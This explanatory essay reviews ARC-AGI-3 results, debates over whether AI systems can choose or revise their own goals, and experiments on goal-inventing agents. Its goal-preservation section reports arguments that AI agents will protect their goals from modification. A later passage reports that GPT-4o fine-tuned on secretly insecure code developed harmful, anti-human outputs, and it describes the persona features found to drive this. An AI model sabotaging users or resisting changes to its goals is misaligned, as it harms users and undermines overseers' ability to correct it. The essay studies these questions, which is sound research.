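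A system that needs few actions to complete a game can still be expensive to run. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, and its best run with the adapter cost $18,817. The semi-private set had 55 games in June, so these runs would have cost about $475 and $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

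Astra can do more with tools. In PRO-LONG, an experimental harness where a model can run code, Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For the maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and patrol movements, and wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The foundation warns against comparing these runs with the results of people, who had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

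### Practising for the format

Using hidden games prevents a model from having seen the particular game in training, but a developer can still train it on thousands of imitations. Developers have plenty to imitate, since anyone can play 25 of the games and the foundation had recorded more than a million plays by May.

*ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that, on earlier ARC puzzles, models matched digits to the right colours without being given the mapping. This strongly suggests that their training data included many ARC puzzles. It doesn't show that the data included the hidden ones, or that familiarity with the format explains the models' scores.

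Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The network's design took account of the grid's two dimensions, and its training included altered copies of the examples. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one data-centre processor. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, close to o3's score on the semi-private ones, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, which are harder but have the same format. Familiarity with this kind of puzzle can therefore be enough to solve three-quarters of ARC-AGI-1, without any other knowledge of the world.

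A model that has played many invented games may have learned to work out the rules of new ones, as Lake and Baroni's network learned to interpret new languages, so practice isn't necessarily cheating. But that network failed on sentences longer than those it had practised on. A model trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 could likewise be very good at small, deterministic grid games and much worse at discovering rules elsewhere.

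The Decoder's report on Opus 5 considers whether training for the format helped the model, and discusses a second, private benchmark called Witness. Developers can't train a model on puzzles that nobody has published, so a big improvement on such a test is better evidence of general ability than the same improvement on ARC-AGI-3. But outsiders can't inspect the puzzles, so they have to trust the author's account of what the puzzles test.

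Researchers could also alter ARC-AGI-3 as Lewis and Mitchell altered the alphabet. They could keep the rules of the hidden games but change the presentation, for example by using hexagonal cells or describing the scene in words. People should need a few more moves to adjust and then do about as well as before. If a model's score collapsed, its earlier score probably depended on practice with the original format.

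### After ARC-AGI-3

The foundation said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system had general intelligence, and it does not claim that Astra has it. It calls Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do, but notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the world. The foundation's own contest requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, and no one has yet won its top prize for ARC-AGI-3.

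Faisal reports that the foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. The new test is aimed at what the organizers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that can't be solved without a new idea. In September the foundation was also looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors.

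Such a test will be hard to mark. The designers of existing tests know every rule, so they can tell at once whether a solver has found it. If the designers of a new test already know the idea a task requires, it is new to the solver at most, and a model trained on most of what people have written may well have seen it. If they don't know the idea, they need another way to judge an answer, such as a proof that a computer can check or a measurement that improves. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this difficulty because a designer chose the goal of every game, and the player only has to discover it.

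## Whether setting one's own objectives requires abstraction

It seems natural to think that a machine would need abstraction to choose goals of its own, and not only to discover goals that someone else has set. Whether it would depends on what "choosing" means, because people use phrases like "setting its own objectives" for at least four abilities. Suppose someone has told a household robot to keep the house tidy:

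| Ability | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The robot sees its owner move shoes off the stairs and works out that she wants the stairs clear | The aim of doing what she wants |
| Subgoal choice | It decides to empty the cupboard before putting the coats away | The goal of a tidy house |
| Goal invention | It decides to learn to fold shirts, because its makers built it to acquire new skills | The drive to learn |
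| Goal revision | It stops pursuing tidiness and pursues the family's comfort instead | Possibly nothing |

Only goal revision changes the final objective, which is whatever the robot pursues for its own sake.

Published definitions divide these abilities differently. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) puts a system at Level 3 if it adapts subgoals to an objective someone else assigned, at Level 4 if it generates its own long-term objectives, and at Level 5 if it defines its core purpose and overrides tasks that conflict with that purpose. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes only two kinds of autonomy, weak (choosing the means to a given goal) and strong (setting one's own goals and values). A robot that invents goals under a fixed drive to learn fits neither kind well.

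Loose definitions also lead to contradictory claims. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) claims that current AI systems cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals based on internal evaluation, while *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* claims that AI agents already generate, prioritize and modify their own objectives. The first claim is wrong about subgoals, since a coding agent that drops a failed plan and tries another has adjusted one. The second is plausible for subgoals, but an agent's ability to change them is not evidence that it can change its final objective.

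### Subgoals as abstract actions

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, offers a precise account of subgoals. Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, R, T, γ)

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of reaching each state after an action, R gives the reward for getting there, and γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. R and γ describe the agent's objective.

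Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that a general-purpose agent cannot work with its raw states and actions alone. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in about four hours, was given a description of the board as 64 squares and a list of legal moves. A robot at a real chessboard gets only camera images and can only drive its motors. The same position looks different from every angle and with every chess set. Konidaris argues that to learn chess in a feasible time, the robot would have to build a description like AlphaZero's for itself, and do the same for every new kind of task.

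Part of this work is state abstraction, which maps the full set of states, S, to a smaller set that is sufficient for the task. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* compares a learner that tracks three yes/no features, and so has 2³ = 8 states to learn about, with learners that track two features and have only four states. Treating different states as equivalent also lets an agent reuse what it has learned. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* gives the example of a driver who has learned to change gear with one hand and quickly learns to use the other, because the gears are in the same order.

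The other part is action abstraction, in which an option bundles a sequence of actions into one choice. An option has an initiation set (the states where the agent can start it), a policy (what to do along the way) and a termination condition (when to stop). *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes a robot that can turn left, turn right and move forward, and also has the option "go to the kitchen", which can be a step in "make dinner". With the three basic actions, there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible sequences of 30 actions. If the robot has an option for each of five rooms, there are only 5³ = 125 possible plans of three options.

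The termination condition is the subgoal. Once the agent has a subgoal, it can give itself an artificial reward for reaching it and learn the policy in the usual way. Choosing a subgoal therefore means setting a small, temporary objective.

Setting one's own objectives can require very little abstraction. One method looks for states that lie on many of the shortest paths between other states. In a building, these are the doorways, and the program finds them by counting paths, without any concept of a door. The resulting option, "go through the doorway", is abstract only in that it leaves out the details of the route. To use it in another building, the agent has to represent what doorways have in common. Badly chosen options can also slow learning, and Konidaris reports that finding the best ones is NP-hard even in a very simple version of the problem, which means no known method stays fast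 as the problem grows.

In Konidaris's account, the reward function varies with the current task, but he leaves open where the tasks come from. He makes a strong case that an agent needs abstraction to pursue many different goals well, but whether it needs abstraction to change its goals is a separate question.

### The argument in steps

The case for goal revision combines a claim about what goals are with a claim about deliberation:

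1. A goal that covers situations the system has never met must refer to abstract properties of those situations.
2. To revise such a goal deliberately, the system must represent it and compare it with alternatives.
3. So a system that deliberately revises such a goal must be capable of abstraction.

Some arithmetic supports the claim about unfamiliar situations. Suppose a situation consists of 20 yes/no features, one of which is whether the stairs are clear. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and the goal "the stairs are clear" covers half of them, or 524,288. A computer could store a list that long, but no household robot could compile it from experience. At one situation a minute, encountering all 524,288 would take about a year without a break, and with 40 features the corresponding list would take more than a million years. A goal that refers to the one relevant feature covers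 every case. It is an abstraction in the strict sense because it drops the other 19 features and still determines whether a situation meets the goal.

The same example shows why goal inference usually needs abstraction. Suppose the robot sees ten random situations and learns whether its owner is satisfied with each. If it considers only goals about a single feature, there are 40 candidates, because she might want any feature to be present or absent. A wrong candidate has at most an even chance of fitting each answer, so the chance that any wrong one fits all ten is below 4%. If the robot instead considers every way of sorting all possible situations into good and bad, the ten answers give it no information about any other situation.

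An agent can invent goals with less abstraction by picking a situation it remembers and trying to return to it, but it can never aim for anything new that way. If there are about 1.05 million possible situations, the number of ways to sort them into good and bad has 315,653 digits. Each way is a possible goal, and almost none can be described much more briefly than by listing which situations are good. To invent useful goals beyond its experience, an agent needs concepts to build them from.

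A goal can be abstract even if the system that pursues it has done no abstracting. A thermostat responds only to a room's temperature because its designer decided that nothing else about the room mattered. The argument that setting one's own objectives requires abstraction therefore depends on the claim that a system must represent its own goal to revise it deliberately.

If revising a goal deliberately means choosing it for what it would bring about, a system that does so must predict what would happen under each goal in situations it hasn't met. A simple program could compare two goals without making such predictions. It could store them as switch settings, try each for a week, and keep whichever leaves its battery fuller, without representing what either one requires. But it could not reject a goal before trying it or think of a third, and its choice would not count as deliberate in this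 sense.

On that reading, the argument works, though partly by definition. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* describes a mainstream view in philosophy and cognitive science that using abstract concepts, which can be combined, is among the most characteristic signs of deliberate thought. Anyone who holds this view has already accepted most of the conclusion. The argument can still be tested, because it implies that a machine that revises its goals for reasons should represent its current goal in a form it also uses for goals it considers and rejects.

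### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar kind of self-evaluation in 1971. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want cigarettes is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. A smoker who also wants her desire to stop to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He contrasted two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants not to be moved by it, while the other, a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Both may take the drug, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart by what they do.

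A second-order desire contains another desire, much as "Anna believes that John loves Mary" contains another relation. It can also be about a craving for cigarettes in general, rather than just today's wish for one. Frankfurt was writing about persons and free will, but his account suggests that revising one's own desires involves both nesting and abstraction.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to machines. Ward counts self-reflection, the ability to evaluate and change oneself, as one condition for being a person. There was already some evidence that language models know facts about themselves and can predict their own behaviour. But Ward knew of no work that tested AI systems for self-reflection, and thought it unclear whether any existing system was capable of it.

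### Changing goals without thinking about them

Training can change what a system pursues without the system thinking about it, because the procedure doesn't require the network to represent its goal. The result may also surprise the trainers because, as Ward points out, an agent trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. For example, if every shoe in the training houses was black, a robot trained to pick up shoes may end up picking up black objects.

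This refutes the broad claim that a machine's objectives can change only if it is capable of abstraction. It does not refute the narrower claim about deliberate revision, although deliberate changes can be hard to distinguish from the effects of training. If the robot chooses which rooms to practise in and its makers train it on the results, its choices help shape its later goals even if it never considers those goals.

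### Reasons to keep a goal

A system that can revise its final goal may still have good reason to leave it alone. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. *Instrumental succession* notes that some critics object to the word because it implies desire. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books but could be changed by a malicious suggestion into one that burns them. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, so it has reason to prevent it.

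Let U be the agent's present goal, written as a function that gives each outcome a value, and let U′ be a possible replacement. The agent should switch only if

E[U | switch to U′] > E[U | keep U]

where E is the expected value. Both sides use U, because the agent has not yet adopted U′. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a hundred if it switches. It will keep its goal, however well it understands ecosystems.

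Müller and Cannon had argued that a machine intelligent enough to reason about ethics would reflect on a monstrous goal and give it up. Häggström replied that such a machine could reflect on its goal, but he expects it to change the goal rarely or never outside special situations, such as a threat. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips meets a more powerful system that can read its code. The system offers the machine 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy the machine and any paperclips the system finds if it refuses. The machine changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

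The paperclip maker can't just pretend to have changed its goal, because the other system can see whether it has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that powerful agents may revise their goals for similar reasons, such as making a promise believable. If they competed fiercely enough, they might all end up with nearly the same goal. In these cases, understanding its own goal helps an agent change it, but each change still serves the goal the agent had before the change.

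The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the idea that a rational agent keeps its final goal. In *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), he calls an agent fully autonomous if it decides for itself what its goal will be, and argues that an AI system with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal. Dennis (2020), in a reply titled *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that such changes are likely, partly because no agent can predict the world perfectly, so even one that would never knowingly change its goal might take an action that changes it by accident.

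Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal. A machine with the fixed aim of serving humanity might make paperclips until it judged that there were enough, then choose something else to make. Dennis expects that Totschnig would deny it full autonomy because it cannot change its highest aim. Since the machine still invents goals under that aim, this part of their disagreement is largely about which abilities should count as autonomy.

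The argument for keeping a goal also assumes that the agent has a settled final goal to judge by. Häggström thinks that people change direction partly because they lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any. Language models may be more like people than like the paperclip maker because, as Ward notes, they can change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. If such a system became better at abstraction and worked out what it was pursuing, it might revise the goal. Or, as Omohundro expects, it might state the goal explicitly so that later versions of itself would preserve it.

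### Fixed drives in LeCun's design

An engineer can also try to prevent an agent from changing its final objective. In LeCun's (2022) proposed design for autonomous machines, the agent chooses actions by predicting how much discomfort they will lead to. Part of this discomfort is intrinsic cost, which comes from basic drives that the agent cannot change, such as avoiding damage. A trainable component predicts future intrinsic cost and implements subgoals. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize intrinsic cost over the long run. The agent also plans with abstract actions and abstract descriptions of the world, which give it new subgoals but do not change its basic drives.

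The drives may have less control than this suggests. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the total cost of a state s as a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic cost and each TC is a trainable cost. A module called the configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator could set the weight for damage to zero, the drive to avoid damage would still exist but would no longer affect the agent's behavior. Keeping the final objective fixed therefore also requires limits on the configurator.

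*AGI and Reflexivity* (2016) describes Joscha Bach's proposal, in which an agent has a set of needs, such as energy, communication and new knowledge, and any need that isn't sufficiently met creates a goal. A designer could link low energy directly to "find a charger", and the agent could act on that goal without abstraction. But a need for knowledge doesn't specify what to learn, so the agent has to represent possible things to learn before it can choose one.

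### When new concepts unsettle an old goal

Learning new concepts can also alter a goal that the agent never meant to change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it may no longer be able to tell which states meet its goal.

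De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. The agent looks for a mapping from states in its new model to states in its old one that lets each model predict the other as well as possible. It then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found this mapping:

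```
              New cell
              1      2      3      4      5
Old cell 1    1      0      0      0      0
Old cell 2    0      1      0.503  0      0
Old cell 3    0      0      0.496  1      0
Old cell 4    0      0      0      0      1
```

The middle cell of the new corridor corresponds about equally to old cells 2 and 3. The right end still corresponds to the right end, so the agent keeps its goal. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 2, however, the second row would give new cell 2 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent would count standing in the middle as half a success. The ends of the corridor are easier to match because they look different from the other cells, while the cells between them all look alike.

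This was the best result from ten runs of a search that found several solutions. Another mapping could have produced a different goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by pursuing only a certain kind of input, such as a reward signal, because its inputs keep their meaning when its model changes. He rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders care about, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

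Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent can tell whether a change would preserve its goal. An agent can do this when it is choosing between paperclips and ecosystems and has concepts for both. But when the concepts themselves change, the old goal assigns no values to the new states until the agent chooses how to translate the goal into the new concepts. Even an agent fully committed to its temperature goal would have to decide what counts as keeping that goal after such a change.

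## Experiments on systems that invent or change their goals

Language lets an agent aim for situations it has never encountered. For example, someone who knows the words "grow" and "tree" can think of growing a tree without ever having seen one grow. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* to build IMAGINE, an "autotelic" agent, meaning one that makes up its own goals and trains itself to reach them.

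### Growing a plant that nobody mentioned

IMAGINE controls a hand in a flat simulated world where each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus and a sofa. The hand can move, grasp things, and bring food or water to the objects. Animals grow with either, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. A simple program plays the part of a parent. It sets out the objects IMAGINE needs for its chosen goal, along with some distractions, and afterwards describes what happened in phrases such as "grasp red cat", but it never gives instructions or rewards.

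The agent repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a goal at random, half the time from phrases it has heard and half the time from phrases it has made up.
2. It tries to reach the goal, and the parent describes the result. Each new description becomes a goal that the agent can choose later.
3. It trains a network to judge whether a phrase fits a scene. The parent's descriptions count as correct for that scene, and known phrases that the parent left out count as incorrect.
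4. It improves its behaviour by reinforcement learning, using this network's judgements as the reward.
5. It makes up new goals by swapping words. If two known phrases differ by one word, it treats the two words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" suggest that "grow" can replace "grasp", so "grasp green tree" gives "grow green tree".

The last step is a crude form of variable binding because it treats a phrase as a pattern with a slot that other words can fill.

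The world has 256 achievable goals. The parent never described some of them, including growing plants, so Colas and colleagues could use them as a test. Agents that made up goals succeeded on 76% of attempts at the test goals, compared with 51% for otherwise identical agents that could not. Before the agents began making up goals, they brought plants food as often as water, as they would for an animal. Once they started practising "grow green tree" and similar goals, their own reward network gave a reward only when they brought water, and they gradually switched to it.

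Only about 45% of the made-up goals were achievable. The rest included "grow red lamp", and the agents tried to achieve such goals by feeding the furniture. When the researchers lowered the achievable share further, the advantage on the test goals was no longer significant, and random strings of words gave no advantage. Making up goals also didn't help agents whose behaviour network took in the whole scene at once. They succeeded on 15% of attempts with made-up goals and 17% without them. The successful agents applied the same network to each object separately, so what they learned about one object carried over to others.

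These results support the claim that an agent needs concepts to invent useful goals beyond its experience. But the designers supplied many of those concepts, including the separation of the scene into objects. The parent's phrases have only three verbs, "go", "grasp" and "grow", so the agent can't invent goals that need other verbs, such as putting the cat on the sofa.

### Choosing what to practise

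Picking goals at random wastes time when most of them are impossible. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the agent, a small language model, practises 25,000 goals in a similar text-based world. 80% of them are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants that feed its prey. Only 25 of the goals (0.1%) involve a carnivore that the agent can grow.

The agent looks for goals on which its performance is changing. A second copy of the language model estimates the probability C(g) of success at goal g, and the agent compares this with an earlier estimate:

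progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

If the agent's estimated success at growing a certain plant has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, that goal scores 0.3. A goal it mastered long ago and an impossible one both score 0. The agent usually chooses goals with probability proportional to their scores, but it sometimes chooses at random so that it can discover new areas of progress.

Because the estimates come from a language model, practice at one goal changes the estimates for similar goals. For goals the agent had never practised, the estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success on every kind of goal without using groups of goals defined by experts, though a method that used such groups learned faster.

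MAGELLAN therefore uses abstraction to choose goals, but it doesn't invent any. Its designers wrote the list of goals and the test of success, and decided that progress was worth pursuing.

### Language models left to themselves

A large language model already has a huge vocabulary for describing goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a model with four billion weights set its own programming tasks and keep notes between runs. They prompted it to be curious. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for detecting perfect numbers, all common exercises in its training data. When it failed to record a task, it often set itself the same one again.

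*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test then covered all six. People guessed correctly 40% of the time during the game and 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to keep brewing a potion they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more and got nearly everything right on the test.

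The models that repeated themselves may have assumed the goal was to brew as many potions as possible, a reasonable guess from a prompt about brewing potions. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its drop between game and test shrank when the researchers prompted it to think step by step. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models have shown more variety. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each island had 12 blocks, a rock and a ring, and the agents had no task. Every hour the island and the agent's working memory reset, and only its files survived. The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out constellations and bowled with the rock. One agent claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then noticed that they had been too quick for real catches.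 It cancelled the record, made its own test of success stricter and tried again.

The agents also learned useful techniques. The researchers later gave them an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. The 12 blocks are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more blocks. Eight of the 13 agents built more than two towers, compared with two of 13 newcomers. In a causal test of what the notes do, the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

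However, the 13 agents were prompted to be curious. Each had a file describing it as naturally curious and easily bored, and received an automatic message urging it to continue whenever it stopped. Their ideas for using 12 blocks, such as bowling and the Big Dipper, also came largely from human culture.

### Goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, started from the goals that people invent. They asked volunteers to make up single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, collected 98 of them, and translated each into a small programming language by hand. In simplified form, one game might be:

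```
throw-in-bin:
    first   the player holds a ball
    then    the ball moves and the player is not holding it
    last    the ball is in the bin
score: 1 point for each throw-in-bin
```

A computer can run this program on a record of someone's play and return the score, so the goal includes its own test of success. Changing "bin" to "desk" produces a different game. Half of the 126 structures in the volunteers' games occurred only once, while the five most common accounted for almost half of all uses. People also relied on common sense about objects, throwing balls and stacking blocks but never proposing to stack balls.

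The researchers then built a system that invents games. It scores a game g with

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) lists 89 features, such as how closely the parts of the game are related, and θ gives each feature a weight. The system learned the weights by telling the volunteers' games apart from randomly damaged copies. An evolutionary search then looked for the highest-scoring game of each of many types.

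A hundred other people rated the results. When the system's games were of a type that volunteers had also invented, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the volunteers' games on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. People found games of new types harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no apparent reason. Games with higher scores also tended to get lower ratings for creativity. Both findings are what one might expect if the system scores games by how much they resemble existing ones.

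The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "do well in school" as a program.

| System | Where its goals come from | What makes a goal worth choosing | Who or what judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | A parent's phrases, with words swapped | Nothing, since it chooses at random | A network trained on the parent's descriptions |
| MAGELLAN | The designers' list | Change in its rate of success | The simulated world |
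| Nachkov and colleagues' agent | A language model | A prompt to be curious | Mostly the agent |
| Cloos and colleagues' agents | A language model | A description of the agent as curious | Mostly the agent |
| Davidson and colleagues' system | Programs in a language the researchers wrote | Resemblance to people's games | The program itself |

Designers specified the least in advance for the language-model agents, but the underlying models had already learned ideas about worthwhile activities from human text. People don't choose their basic drives or the culture they grow up in either, so the agents can still count as inventing goals despite this influence. But none of these systems evaluated whether to keep the drive it started with, so the experiments provide no evidence of deliberate goal revision.

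### A change of character

A model's goals can also change without the model or its trainers choosing it. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original model. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

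In a control experiment, the flawed code was the same, but the users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model showed almost no misalignment, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the change. The misaligned model seems to have picked up what its training examples implied about the character of an assistant that would secretly sabotage its users.

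Later studies looked for that character inside the network. Like the researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, they broke the activity into features. Their tool, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activity h at some layer as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction in the space of activity, and each a is how active that feature is. Most features are inactive at any moment. Researchers can compare the features before and after training. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of one direction to h, then observe how its answers change.

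*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the most effective feature for steering the original model towards misalignment was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". In the training data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, it was most active on those meant to change the assistant's persona.

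Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly released models. Training on misaligned examples strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened ones linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. Steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment, which is stronger evidence that these features sustain the problem. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found many stories about villains and domination. Showing that such stories create the features would require training a model without those stories.

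A persona feature is abstract because it represents something about the speaker's character, whether the subject is code, medicine or politics. This could explain why training on one subject affects the others. A model trained on bad code that stored a separate response for every case would have learned only to write bad code. Abstraction therefore helps a system choose its goals, but it can also spread a change that the system never considered.

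It is less clear that the model's objective changed. Most of the misaligned GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and giving an answer in favour of enslaving humans is not the same as trying to enslave them. An actor can also speak a villain's lines without adopting the villain's aims. To show that the objective changed, researchers would need to show the model pursuing the same harmful end across many steps and finding another route when the first one fails.

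### Who chooses the problems

By late 2026, people were using AI systems to work on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *After Claude's breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* reports that software has checked the proof's 17 million lines of code. Experts are still trying to understand the proof, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* OpenAI has also released 722 papers of results from an internal model, though Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* says the company has retracted some because of mistakes.

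People chose the two famous problems long before any of these systems existed; Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Alpöge helped plan the proof strategy and guided the search. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, it said people still set its research priorities. In Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи*, a Russian news report, the academician Alexei Khokhlov says AI systems solve problems people have posed but do not yet formulate scientific problems themselves.

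An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis comes closer to a system choosing its own problem. According to ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu*, Jarred Sumner, a developer at Anthropic, told Claude to work on the hypothesis and left the mathematical decisions to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and proved a weaker result. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

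Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* says that Sumner and Claude turned to this more realistic objective together, so it is unclear who chose it. It was a good choice, because the mathematician Youness Lamzouri has since confirmed Claude's progress by a more intuitive method and taken it further. But even if Claude chose the objective alone, it was a subgoal within a problem that Sumner had given it.

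Computer programs have generated mathematical questions for decades. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM started with about a hundred basic concepts and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It used about 250 rules written by Lenat to rate what was interesting, and mathematicians already knew both ideas. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, reports that a new alliance of Chinese institutions plans to build AI models that generate conjectures.

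Generating questions is much easier than telling which ones matter. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to mathematics, and that people are needed to recognize the valuable ones. A mathematician writing in Nautilus makes a similar case using compressed sensing, a technique that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. He believes that current models would not have asked the questions that led to it. In February 2026, The Indian Express's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. His remark predates most of the year's results, and the other two articles give opinions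 about what models could do without testing them.

Existing benchmarks don't settle the question either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) says that the benchmark's games reward players for setting their own goals when the objective is unclear, but each game still has an objective that its designer chose. A direct test would have AI systems and mathematicians each propose problems, then ask other mathematicians to choose which ones to work on without knowing who proposed them. Stronger evidence would come years later, from seeing whose problems had led to further discoveries.
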